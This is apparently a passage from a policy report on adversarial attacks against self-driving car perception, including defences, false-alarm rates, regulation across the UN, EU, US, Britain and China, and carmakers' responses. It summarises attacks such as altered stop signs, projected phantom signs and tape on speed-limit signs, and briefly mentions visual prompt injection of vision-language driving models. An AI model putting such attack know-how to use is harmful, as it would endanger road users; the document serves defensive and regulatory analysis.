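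One defence was tested against a printed SysAdv patch on a real stop sign. Between 8 and 4 metres, the undefended detector failed in every frame. With the defence, the average failure rate over the approach was 5.8%. In a third party's recordings from a vehicle moving at 20 km/h, the defence reduced the failure rate from 72–76% to about 34%. It added 3% to the running time on a normal road. During an attack, processing took about five times as long, which still allowed 13.9 frames a second.

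A second version keeps all ten detectors on. It takes 13 times as long as the undefended detector and ran at only 5.4 frames a second on the same vehicle computer. Its ordinary accuracy is slightly lower (average precision of 0.541 instead of 0.562). Wu and colleagues tested this version against attackers who knew everything except the random numbers, and the attacks' success rate rose only from 19.5% to 25.7%. They don't report the same test for the faster version, which can't detect that a sign has disappeared if it never detected the sign in the first place. An adaptive attacker would therefore try to hide the sign from far away. Neither version defends against false objects.

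Other checks have done worse. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes a pattern that hides pedestrians from roadside cameras. NapGuard, a program for detecting adversarial patches, flagged it in only 1 of 525 real-world images. Trying to repair the image can also cause errors. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested two correction methods on cameras behind scratched glass. In daylight, they left roughly 30% to 45% of the error in estimated distance, and one shifted distances by 7.8% when there was no attack.

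Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences failed against their repeating-pattern attack on stereo cameras. They propose a check based on similarity scores, which measure how well each possible match between the two images fits. Several nearly equal scores can show that a distance is doubtful even when it looks reasonable, and the system can then suppress the false reading. An ordinary fence might also trigger the check, though the stereo reading there really is doubtful.

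### Fifty false alarms a day

A very accurate attack detector can still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Take an invented detector that wrongly flags one sign in 100,000, in an invented fleet that passes five million signs a day:

5,000,000 / 100,000 = 50 false alarms a day

The fleet gets those 50 alarms even if nobody attacks it. If one car a day also meets an altered sign and the detector always catches it, only 1 alarm in 51 is real. An operator who investigates every alarm will spend nearly all that effort on harmless signs.

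Current experiments are also far too small to establish a false-alarm rate as low as one in 100,000. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 clean images. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on that many, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate per sign, the hypothetical fleet would have 15,000 false alarms a day.

The unit of the false-alarm rate also matters. A detector that checks 20 frames a second and is wrong on one frame in 100,000 raises a false alarm about every 83 minutes in every car. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real attack.

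### When stopping is the hazard

When an automated driving system can't continue safely, it aims for a minimal risk condition, which usually means pulling over or stopping with the hazard lights on. This works well if perception fails on a quiet street. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that stopping in a motorway traffic lane is usually not considered safe, because the traffic behind is moving much faster, and that the hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop. But a car with unreliable perception may struggle to find the hard shoulder. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a car has to assess its surroundings before it can judge any manoeuvre to be low-risk.

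Stopped cars endanger other people too. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such incidents. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, one reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. None of these cases involved an adversarial example.

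An attacker can exploit a car that stops whenever its attack detector raises an alarm. The attacker no longer needs a pattern that fools the main network, only one that triggers the detector, and this is easier when the detector is more sensitive. The defence replaces a possible crash with an obstruction, which is worthwhile on a slow street but still helps a protester or robber who wants the car to stop.

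Slowing down is often a better first response. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 15 metres to stop from 30 mph needs much less from 20 mph:

15 × (20/30)² ≈ 6.7 metres

The car also gets more frames in which to detect the sign correctly, and it keeps moving if the alarm was false.

Another defence is to replace a suspect software module with a verified backup, as in a design by Tsai and colleagues. In tests on a small research car, their system detected attacks that blinded the car's depth camera or tampered with its software. Neither is an adversarial example, so the tests don't show how well the system would recognise one. The backup must also have different weaknesses from the module it replaces, or a transfer attack could fool both. The same is true of emergency braking, which worked much better in the OpenPilot simulations when it had its own sensor.

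### Using the whole fleet

A fleet can check one car's alarm against those from other cars passing the same sign. Suppose the invented fleet's five million daily passes are spread evenly over 100,000 signs, so each sign gets 50 passes a day. If the 50 daily false alarms fall at random, two will land on the same sign on the same day only about once in 80 days. An altered sign could set off dozens. An operator who waited for a second alarm at the same sign that day would avoid nearly all the random false ones, but the first car would have to handle the sign without help. Harmless oddities, such as an unusual sticker, would still cause repeated alarms, but a person would need to look at each only once.

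This works only if the detector notices the attack. Comparing each trip with a stored map can catch a hidden stop sign that no detector flagged, since the map shows a sign that the car didn't report. The comparison can't distinguish an attack from a sign that somebody has removed, but the operator would want to know about both.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Remote review of uncertain situations | In use at Waymo |
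| Fleet-wide software updates | In use at Waymo |
| Map comparison | Used for driving in a research car, proposed here as an alarm for altered signs |
| Anomaly reports between vehicles | Proposed |
| Monitoring for the symptoms of an attack | Proposed |

Remote review can become backlogged when many cars ask for help at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, which they treat as four-way stops, though they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that a spike in requests created a backlog and that the delays added to the congestion. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to fix if remote staff handle each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in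 emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews in a disaster.

Waymo's remote staff already help at about 1,760 stops a day in California, so they could easily handle fifty extra requests a day, but not fifteen thousand. Remote review also takes time, and a car travelling at 30 mph covers 134 metres in ten seconds, so review can protect the first car only if that car slows down while it waits.

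After the power cut, Waymo began sending its fleet information about outages so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That reduces the backlog, but the cars also ask for help less often. An operator worried about attacks might want them to ask more often, so the same update can make attacks a bigger problem.

Updates can reach a whole fleet without taking it off the road. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo used one in November 2026 to carry out a recall over closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic. An operator could warn every car about an altered sign in the same way.

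Sharing reports directly between vehicles is less developed. Tsai and colleagues note that it fails when no other vehicle is in range, and a vehicle could also send false reports. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) proposes to catch false data by measuring the overlap between the objects detected in successive frames. The overlap was around 0.8 normally and well below 0.3 under attack. As with the Qualcomm score, a single missing sign would barely change the result. If one of 20 objects disappears, the overlap is still 0.95.

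*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) proposes monitoring each car for symptoms such as unusual steering or slow processing. In the paper's tests on small research cars, false lane lines from a projector changed the steering but barely affected processing time. A monitor would have to detect such an attack from the steering alone, which would be hard because a car following a false line steers much like one following a real bend.

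## What do laws and standards require?

No major vehicle market appears to require cars to pass a test with adversarial road signs before they go on sale. The main binding rule on attacks, UN Regulation 155, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks, but its list of threats deals mostly with hacking. US federal guidance mentions altered road signs but is voluntary. The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples, but most of its duties don't apply directly to cars.

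The protection a rule gives depends on whether it covers attacks that deceive sensors and neural networks, whether it requires tests for such attacks, and whether anyone other than the manufacturer checks the results.

### A threat list built around hacking

Governments agree on international vehicle rules in a forum run by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In the EU, Britain, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer can't sell a vehicle model without type approval, which is official certification that the model meets the rules. UNECE's cybersecurity rule dates from 2020, and its current text is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). The rule has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance* from the car security company VicOne.

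Approval works in stages:

1. The manufacturer gets a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cyber security management system, meaning the processes it uses to find and treat risks.
2. For each vehicle type, it assesses the risks from every threat on the regulation's list and "any other relevant risk".
3. It adds protections in proportion to those risks and tests whether they work.
4. A government approval authority, or a test organisation acting for it, checks the documents and tests a vehicle.
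5. The manufacturer reports at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

In the fourth stage, an outside authority tests a sample of the protections that the manufacturer has documented, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rated high. If the manufacturer rated altered signs as a low risk, the authority could still test for them but probably won't.

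The threat list covers some perception attacks better than others. One entry, "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", seems to fit laser pulses aimed at a lidar. But it comes under a heading about connectivity, and the listed remedy is to put security controls on systems with remote access. That wouldn't help a lidar, which has to accept light from outside to work.

Another entry, under the heading of physical manipulation of systems, concerns manipulating the information that a sensor collects. Its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, so the entry fits a film stuck over a camera quite well. It might also cover an altered stop sign, which changes what the camera records. However, the other examples under that heading involve adding or replacing hardware on the vehicle, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of tampering with the car rather than the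 road.

A third entry covers accepting information from an untrusted source. The remedy is to verify that messages are authentic, which works for digital messages with a cryptographic signature but not for a stop sign, which has none.

The regulation's definitions also leave it unclear whether altered signs are covered. It defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A sticker on a sign doesn't touch any component, but the regulation defines a threat broadly enough to include anything that might cause an unwanted incident. The requirement to consider any other relevant risk is therefore probably the best legal basis for asking a manufacturer about altered signs.

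In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gao calls the regulation's coverage of adversarial attacks on sensors "somewhat limited". A British proposal from April 2026 would revise the threat list. The threats listed in *UN R155* (2026), a summary on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, include false messages, malicious code and unauthorised access, which again are mainly forms of hacking.

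### One altered sign, three standards

Manufacturers usually use technical standards to show that they comply with a regulation. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, notes that the requirements of Regulation 155 correspond closely to ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers identify how an attack could cause harm, then rate how severe the harm would be and how feasible the attack is. They can judge feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. The two ratings give a risk level, and the manufacturer decides whether to reduce the risk or accept it.

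An altered stop sign could cause severe harm, including death. The feasibility of the attack is harder to rate, because designing a pattern takes expertise, but putting it up takes a minute and no access to the car. Wang and colleagues found a low average success rate on production cars, but some of their patterns fooled one of the cars, C2. If C2's manufacturer had relied on the average, it could have wrongly concluded that the attack was unlikely to work, and it would have needed to test its own car to discover the problem.

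ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera misreading a sign in low sun, but explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats. It therefore covers a stop sign with a few random stickers, but arguably not one with stickers designed to fool the network, even if the two signs look much the same to a driver.

Randomly placed stickers can be a safety problem. Gao placed two small patches at random positions on traffic signs in digital images and found that an older detector got 147 of 732 detections wrong (20%). A manufacturer that followed ISO 21448 carefully should find and reduce such errors. But tests with random stickers, like tests with random noise, are weak evidence of how a detector handles stickers designed to fool it.

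The newest of the three, ISO/PAS 8800, dates from 2024 and deals with safety risks from errors in a vehicle's AI, so questions about how a network behaves on unusual inputs fit naturally within its scope. A UN working group has used it in a catalogue of 23 risks from AI in vehicles, which lists the standards that could help with each. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these risks include poisoned training data and insufficient test coverage.

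If different teams apply these standards, an altered sign could end up being no team's responsibility. The cybersecurity team might see no intrusion, the team working on ISO 21448 might see a deliberate attack, and the AI team might test only the kinds of input it expects in ordinary traffic. The standards do not prevent a manufacturer from giving one team the whole problem, so the gap is partly organisational. Broader guidance, such as BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, may help. It covers levels 3 and 4 and deals mainly with safety, but also outlines cybersecurity considerations.

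### The global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UNECE forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the rules come in two versions with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (the GTR) is for countries to adopt through their own laws, including countries such as the United States where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

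UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185 because the treaty behind it gives governments six months to object.

The rules center on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and drives on real roads as the three sources of test evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety case, management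 system and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes requirements from the draft GTR, including that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to its driving. These requirements set no numerical thresholds, so a manufacturer can't, for instance, look up how often its car may miss a stop sign.

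AUTOCRYPT describes the GTR as consistent with Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, so the question of whether an altered sign counts as a cyber threat arises again under the new rules.

The rules' general safety standard may matter more. It requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver and to prevent injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A competent driver can easily read a stop sign with an adversarial sticker on it, and after nearly a decade of published attacks, it would be hard to argue that such a sticker was unforeseeable. A car that doesn't stop at the sign has arguably fallen short of the standard, regardless of who put the sticker there or why.

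The weakness of this argument is that a safety case covers many situations together. A manufacturer could accept that its car handles altered signs worse than a person does, but argue that it does better almost everywhere else. The approval authority would then have to decide whether the remaining risk is unreasonable, with no agreed figure for how common such signs are.

The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes draft guidance that bases the choice of scenarios on the system, the conditions it is designed for, and the claims in its safety case. The tests can include situations outside those conditions. An authority could therefore put an altered sign on the test track, though the summary includes no requirement to do so.

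The same guidance creates a difficulty for cars that use vision-language models. Automated driving systems need a way to detect and respond to instructions from road-safety agents such as police officers, and the British text lists written signs as one form of instruction. A manufacturer could make its car ignore all text held up at the roadside to prevent visual prompt injection, but it would then need another way to comply, such as remote staff.

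These rules apply only to automated driving systems. Most cars with automated functions have driver assistance instead, which separate UN rules cover. The text of those rules on EUR-Lex leaves responsibility with the driver, who still has to stop if the car misses an altered stop sign. Regulation 155 covers the cybersecurity of both kinds of car.

### Unfinished work on AI

UN working groups are still discussing how to regulate the neural networks themselves. An earlier draft of their reference document on AI said that current rules may need evaluation because AI has particular testing needs, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A version from June 2026 lists seven risks that are present throughout an AI system's life, including poor documentation and weak organisational governance (GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*).

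In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover how a manufacturer handles training data, develops and checks models, and monitors them in use. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) presents it as a way to avoid product-specific AI tests and repeated vehicle approvals whenever an AI model changes. If regulators adopted this approach, they would audit a manufacturer's procedure for testing altered signs rather than test the car on the signs themselves.

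Japan raised a separate concern about end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Their errors are hard to reproduce and trace to a cause. An investigator would also find it harder to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake, because there might be no separate list of detected signs to inspect.

### The European Union names the threat

In February 2021, a few weeks after Regulation 155 entered into force, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a report on AI in autonomous driving with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The report covers adversarial examples in computer vision and physical attacks on autonomous vehicles, and it sets out attack scenarios. It also recommends systematic security checks of AI models and their data, but manufacturers had no duty to follow this advice.

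*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's binding rules for type approval of fully automated vehicles. An authority assesses the manufacturer's safety concept, audits its safety management and tests the vehicle in situations such as a blocked lane or another car cutting in. Gao found that the 2022 text doesn't thoroughly address adversarial attacks on perception. The European Commission has since amended the regulation, most recently in March 2026.

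The AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI in general, is much more explicit. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the protections must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article calls these adversarial examples or model evasion, and an altered stop sign fits the description.

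But under Article 2, most of the Act does not apply to products covered by certain older laws, including vehicles that need type approval. Instead, the Act amends the EU's vehicle safety law so that the Commission must take its requirements for high-risk AI "into account" when it writes new rules for AI safety components in automated vehicles. Article 15 could therefore affect cars through a future revision of Regulation 2022/1426. The Commission would still have to decide what "appropriate" protection means for a car and whether to require a test.

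In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties. A delay would make little direct difference to carmakers, because most of those duties don't apply to them.

### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The clearest official warning about these attacks is in the 2022 cybersecurity guidance from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. The agency asks manufacturers to consider the risk that someone will manipulate a vehicle's sensors, for example by modifying road signs, jamming or spoofing lidar and radar, blinding cameras, or triggering false positives in machine-learning systems. The guidance is voluntary and sets no test, and nobody checks whether manufacturers have followed it.

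Federal safety standards are binding, but manufacturers certify their own compliance, and no standard covers the perception of automated driving systems. In 2025, NHTSA announced changes to existing standards, such as those for gear displays, windscreen wipers and lights, that would adapt them to driverless vehicles.

NHTSA can also act after a vehicle has gone on sale. If a weakness creates an unreasonable safety risk, the agency can treat it as a defect and seek a recall. This could apply to a car that reliably misreads altered signs, but someone would first have to find the weakness and show that it was serious.

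The GTR doesn't automatically change American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to notify the UN if it can't. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" turn it into regulations. One reason may be that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a safety case.

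In July 2026, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The comment period runs until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists fifteen possible chapters, on subjects from safety cases to work zones. None of the titles mentions cybersecurity or attacks, though the chapter on advanced testing could cover them.

The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority and replace many state rules with a federal framework. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

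For now, states decide whether driverless cars can operate. California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles. To get one for driverless vehicles, a manufacturer has to certify that its vehicles can detect and respond to cyberattacks, unauthorised intrusions and "false or spurious messages or vehicle control commands". This wording seems aimed at digital messages rather than physical ones such as a false speed limit sign. For this requirement, the state relies on the manufacturer's certification rather than a test of its own.

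### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. Its safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which raises the same argument about altered signs as the UN rules do. The Act doesn't name adversarial examples, but the government could still add details through regulations and guidance before the full system is running, which it has planned for the second half of 2027.

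The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks rather than assign blame. They may be better placed than police to examine why a car missed a sign, provided someone tells them about the incident.

In England and Wales, it is already an offence to interfere with a traffic sign when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. An adversarial sticker may look harmless, but courts also take into account what the accused knew, so someone who designed one to make cars run a stop sign could probably still be guilty. The law deters some attackers but does not make the cars harder to fool.

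China's mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It is more specific than Regulation 155 because it sets out technical requirements and ways to test them. These mainly cover a vehicle's external connections, communications, software updates and data, so a manufacturer could pass without testing how the car responds to an altered road sign.

China has also been preparing mandatory rules for automated driving. Its representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the rules build on the draft GTR with additional and more detailed provisions. Such provisions could make it easier to add a specific test for deceptive signs, but they don't guarantee one.

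### Who would have to report an attack?

Suppose a robotaxi misses an altered stop sign and crosses the junction without hitting anything. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to monitor its vehicles for attacks, keep data that would help investigators analyse those attacks, and report the outcome of its monitoring at least once a year. But the manufacturer could report this incident as an attack only if it noticed the missed sign and recognised that an attack had caused it.

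The new UN rules require continuous monitoring and a data store for safety-relevant events, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Camera images would be especially useful for investigating a suspected attack on a road sign, because a record of speed and braking wouldn't show what the sign looked like.

Governments are still working out what manufacturers must report. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to broaden the reporting of cybersecurity incidents. An earlier draft required them to report an incident when a safety-relevant electronic control unit, a computer that runs some of the vehicle's functions, had been "compromised". The proposal would extend this to any identified threat to such a unit. This would cover more attempted hacks, but it would still be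 unclear whether an altered road sign counts.

The missed sign might be reportable as a performance problem instead. SAE has proposed guidance under which such a problem is an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one. That is sensible for random errors, but an attack at a single junction would look rare across a whole fleet even if every car that passed the sign failed. Analysts would need to measure frequency by place as well as by mile.

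In the United States, NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes involving automated driving systems and level 2 driver assistance, so companies don't have to report a missed sign that doesn't lead to a crash. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for three more years, with simpler requirements that focus on the most safety-critical information. The simpler requirements reduce the burden on companies but don't make the reports better at revealing attacks that cause no harm the first time.

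California's rules come closer. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer must pass it on to the DMV. The car that ran the stop sign could therefore enter the official record, but only if an officer saw the violation. The DMV's 2025 proposals also include reports of hard braking and immobilised vehicles, which would be more useful for spotting false obstacles than for spotting hidden signs.

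### How the rules compare

| Rule or guidance | Binding on carmakers? | Covers deception of sensors or models? | Requires an adversarial test? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes, in countries that apply it | Some sensor interference, altered signs unclear | Security tests, but none specified for signs | Approval authority or its test organisation |
| UN Regulation 185 and the GTR | Yes for 185 where applied, GTR only through national law | Through general safety duties and Regulation 155 | No, left to the safety case and assessor | Approval authority, or the national system |
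| ISO/SAE 21434 | No, but widely used for Regulation 155 | Attacks in general | None specified for signs | Manufacturer and auditors |
| ISO 21448 | No | Leaves out deliberate attacks | No | Manufacturer and auditors |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | AI errors in general | None specified for signs | Manufacturer and auditors |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | Not in detail | No, tests cover driving situations | Approval authority |
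| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not directly | Yes, by name | Protection "where appropriate" | Depends on future vehicle rules |
| NHTSA guidance, 2022 | No | Yes, including altered signs | No | Nobody |
| California permits | Yes, for driverless operation | False messages and commands | No | DMV, relying on certification |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Yes, once fully in force | Not by name | Not in the Act | Government |
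| China's GB 44495 | Yes | Mainly connections and data | Tests for hacking | Official test bodies |

The AI Act and NHTSA's guidance are the most explicit texts, though neither binds carmakers. Regulation 155 has the strongest system of outside checks, but it leaves unclear whether manufacturers have to consider the threat of altered signs.

### Should regulators require an adversarial test?

The best argument for requiring a test is that manufacturers currently decide whether adversarial examples are worth testing for. Those with the weakest perception systems have the least reason to test, and a car can have a good crash record despite this weakness. A required test would give authorities evidence they can't get any other way.

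Basic tests are also fairly cheap. Wang and colleagues found C2's weakness using printed signs and an empty parking structure. An approval authority could run the same tests, and it would have far more resources and the manufacturer's help.

Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to test their security measures before approval, even though hacking methods change too quickly for a fixed test. Opponents can raise the same objection to a test for adversarial examples, but it is a reason to update the test regularly and doesn't by itself justify having none.

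A more serious objection is that manufacturers can train for a test they know in advance. The detector that Wu and colleagues trained on patched stop signs became much better at resisting patches on those signs but no better at resisting patches that hid people. An official test that used only stop signs would have shown a large improvement even though pedestrians were no safer.

A small test can also miss a vulnerable car. Since two of the six stop-sign patterns worked on C2, an authority that picked one of the six at random would have passed the car two times out of three, and one that picked three would still have passed it one time in five:

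(4/6) × (3/5) × (2/4) = 1/5

A strict adversarial test could make cars less safe in ordinary traffic, because some defences reduce accuracy on unaltered signs. A manufacturer under pressure to pass might accept that loss, so regulators would also have to set a minimum accuracy for unaltered signs.

Secret patterns would solve part of the problem. Suppose a car fails on 10% of the patterns in a large collection, and the authority tests it with 20 chosen at random. The probability that the car passes all 20 is:

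0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

The authority would catch the weakness in 88% of cases, and the manufacturer couldn't train on the exact patterns. But this works only if the patterns in the collection resemble those an attacker would use, and a capable attacker would look for one outside the collection.

In an adaptive test, independent testers would get access to the perception software, design attacks against that particular car, and measure whether the whole car still behaves safely. This would come closer to showing the worst case than any fixed list of attacks could. But it would cost more, require rare expertise and vary with the skill of the testers. A single failure wouldn't necessarily justify refusing approval, since a determined team with full access can probably fool any current system in some conditions.

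Software updates add to the work of testing, because retraining a network can remove old weaknesses and create new ones. Repeating a full physical test after every update would be slow and might discourage manufacturers from fixing ordinary faults. Manufacturers could instead run a large set of digital attacks on each new version and repeat the physical tests only when the results changed substantially.

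The case for requiring adversarial testing therefore seems stronger than the case for a fixed pass mark. A testing requirement would fit the new UN rules without much change. Guidance could call for every safety case to include results from adaptive attacks, and authorities could check those results with patterns the manufacturer hasn't seen. Turning the requirement into an American safety standard would be harder, because a test that depends on the testers' ingenuity isn't easily made specific and objective. NHTSA could still recommend adversarial testing in the guidance it is now rewriting.

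## How have manufacturers and operators responded?

No major market seems to require a test with altered signs, so companies mostly decide for themselves how to respond when researchers report an attack that works. Tesla and Mobileye have usually disputed that such attacks matter, most often by arguing that a driver is supposed to be watching. That argument doesn't apply to robotaxis, which Tesla now also runs. Tesla's bug bounty programme doesn't pay for attacks that alter a car's surroundings, and Waymo's excludes its vehicles altogether.

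### Stickers and a gamepad

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes three weaknesses and gives Tesla's reply to each. One was a conventional hack, in which the researchers broke into the car's computers and steered it with a gamepad. Tesla accepted that finding and said it had already fixed the main flaw with updates in 2017 and 2018.

The other two attacks fooled the cameras. An image on a television in front of the windscreen started the wipers, and stickers on the road led the car into the oncoming lane. Tesla didn't deny that either attack worked, but it called the lane attack "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to. The report wasn't eligible for a reward, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. The Register (2019) couldn't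 establish whether Tesla had fully fixed the lane and wiper flaws.

Tesla was more receptive a few months later, when the security company Regulus Cyber misled a Model 3 with false satellite-navigation signals. Tesla said the test showed no weakness specific to its cars, but that it was "taking steps to introduce safeguards in the future" (The Truth About Cars' *Hackers Do the Dirty to Another Tesla Model 3* (2019)).

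### Projected signs and a strip of tape

Mobileye's firmest denial followed a test in which a drone projected a false speed limit sign onto a building, and a Mobileye device reported to the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* describes a call in which senior executives insisted that there was no exploit, vulnerability or flaw, because the system had detected a picture of a sign and read it. They were partly right, since this device only informs the driver. But they also said that the same level of recognition would be enough for semi-autonomous vehicles, because other data such as GPS would catch the errors.

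In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) fooled Teslas and the Mobileye device, and kept both companies informed by email from early May to 19 October. Tesla replied that Autopilot is only for "a fully attentive driver", according to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a Wired article that the researchers' university reposted (Cyber@BGU). Mirsky answered that people don't pay full attention while using Autopilot, so someone has to deal with the threat regardless of Tesla's warnings.

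The researchers also offered a defence that judges an object by its light, context, surface and depth. In their tests it caught 99.4% of phantoms without a false alarm. It would probably do worse on the road, but it weakened the argument that nothing could be done about phantoms with a camera alone.

The security company McAfee found that a short strip of tape could make two 2016 Teslas read a 35 mph limit as 85 and speed up. It told Tesla and Mobileye, which had supplied the cameras, about 90 days before publishing. Both were grateful, but neither announced plans to fix the cars already on the road. The closest thing to an announced fix was Mobileye's statement that its newer cameras handled such signs. McAfee tried one of them in a 2020 car and couldn't reproduce the error, though it did little testing.

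*The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reports Mobileye's argument that the altered sign could fool a person too. That may be true, since many people who saw the sign didn't realise it had been altered. But a driver who read "85" on an ordinary street would probably doubt the number, whereas the cars accelerated. Mobileye's argument is therefore a reasonable defence of how the camera read the sign, but it does little to justify the cars' response.

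### The car nobody named

Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers of all four cars in their NDSS 2025 study what they had found. They made a particular effort to inform the maker of C2, whose stop-sign recognition failed against two of their patterns. They report no replies, so it isn't publicly known whether that company accepted the result, disputed it or changed its software.

The researchers didn't disclose which car produced which results, to protect the companies. This makes an attacker's work only slightly harder. Testing a car takes a few hours, so an attacker with access to all five models on the researchers' list could probably identify C2 within a few days. But someone who owns one of the five can't find out whether it is the vulnerable one. McAfee, by contrast, named the companies after waiting 90 days, which let reporters ask them for an explanation.

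### What Tesla and Waymo will pay for

An undated notice on Bugcrowd, the platform that handles Tesla's rewards for finding security flaws, offers $50,000 to $100,000 to anyone who can remotely run their own code on a computer such as Autopilot's. It offers nothing for "Confusing Autopilot by modifying the environment, such as adding lines to the road". The notice jokingly labels these "CWE-XKCD-1958 attacks", after a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and a web comic about fake lane lines. In the comic, a character worried about such tricks realises that they would also work on human drivers, and that most people aren't murderers.

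An earlier version of Tesla's reward rules offered up to $15,000 and didn't list this exclusion. On its *Product Security* page, Tesla promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its guidelines, but limits their research to the security of parts such as the infotainment system and Tesla's own control units. The page doesn't mention perception.

Waymo takes part in Google's reward programme, but research on its vehicles and driving software is "not in scope". The programme's published rules cover Waymo's website and apps, and mainly concern the protection of users' data. Waymo also warns riders that it may take legal action if they tamper with a car's security controls.

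There are sensible reasons to exclude these attacks. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* quotes Enrique Dans, a business school professor who largely sided with Tesla, saying the lane problem was "not a bug". Nassi and colleagues also say phantoms aren't bugs, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They see a fundamental flaw in models that never learned to distinguish a real object from a picture of one.

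A reward programme works best when engineers can fix each reported flaw. Thousands of patterns might fool one network for the same reason, and paying for each could encourage people to experiment on public roads. A company could avoid both problems by inviting researchers to a closed track and paying only for attacks that change what the whole car does. Tesla's and Waymo's published rules don't include this option, though either company may do such testing privately.

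The exclusions matter more for robotaxis than for cars on sale. Wang and colleagues could test production cars without the manufacturers' help because anyone can buy or rent them. But researchers can ride in a Waymo only as passengers, on public roads where an altered sign might endanger other people.

### Safety cases and other publications

Zoox published its safety case framework in August 2026, three weeks after recalling every robotaxi it owned, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). The framework adds up the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the fleet's operations to predict a single rate of collisions, injuries and deaths. Zoox checks this rate before it releases any software that affects safety.

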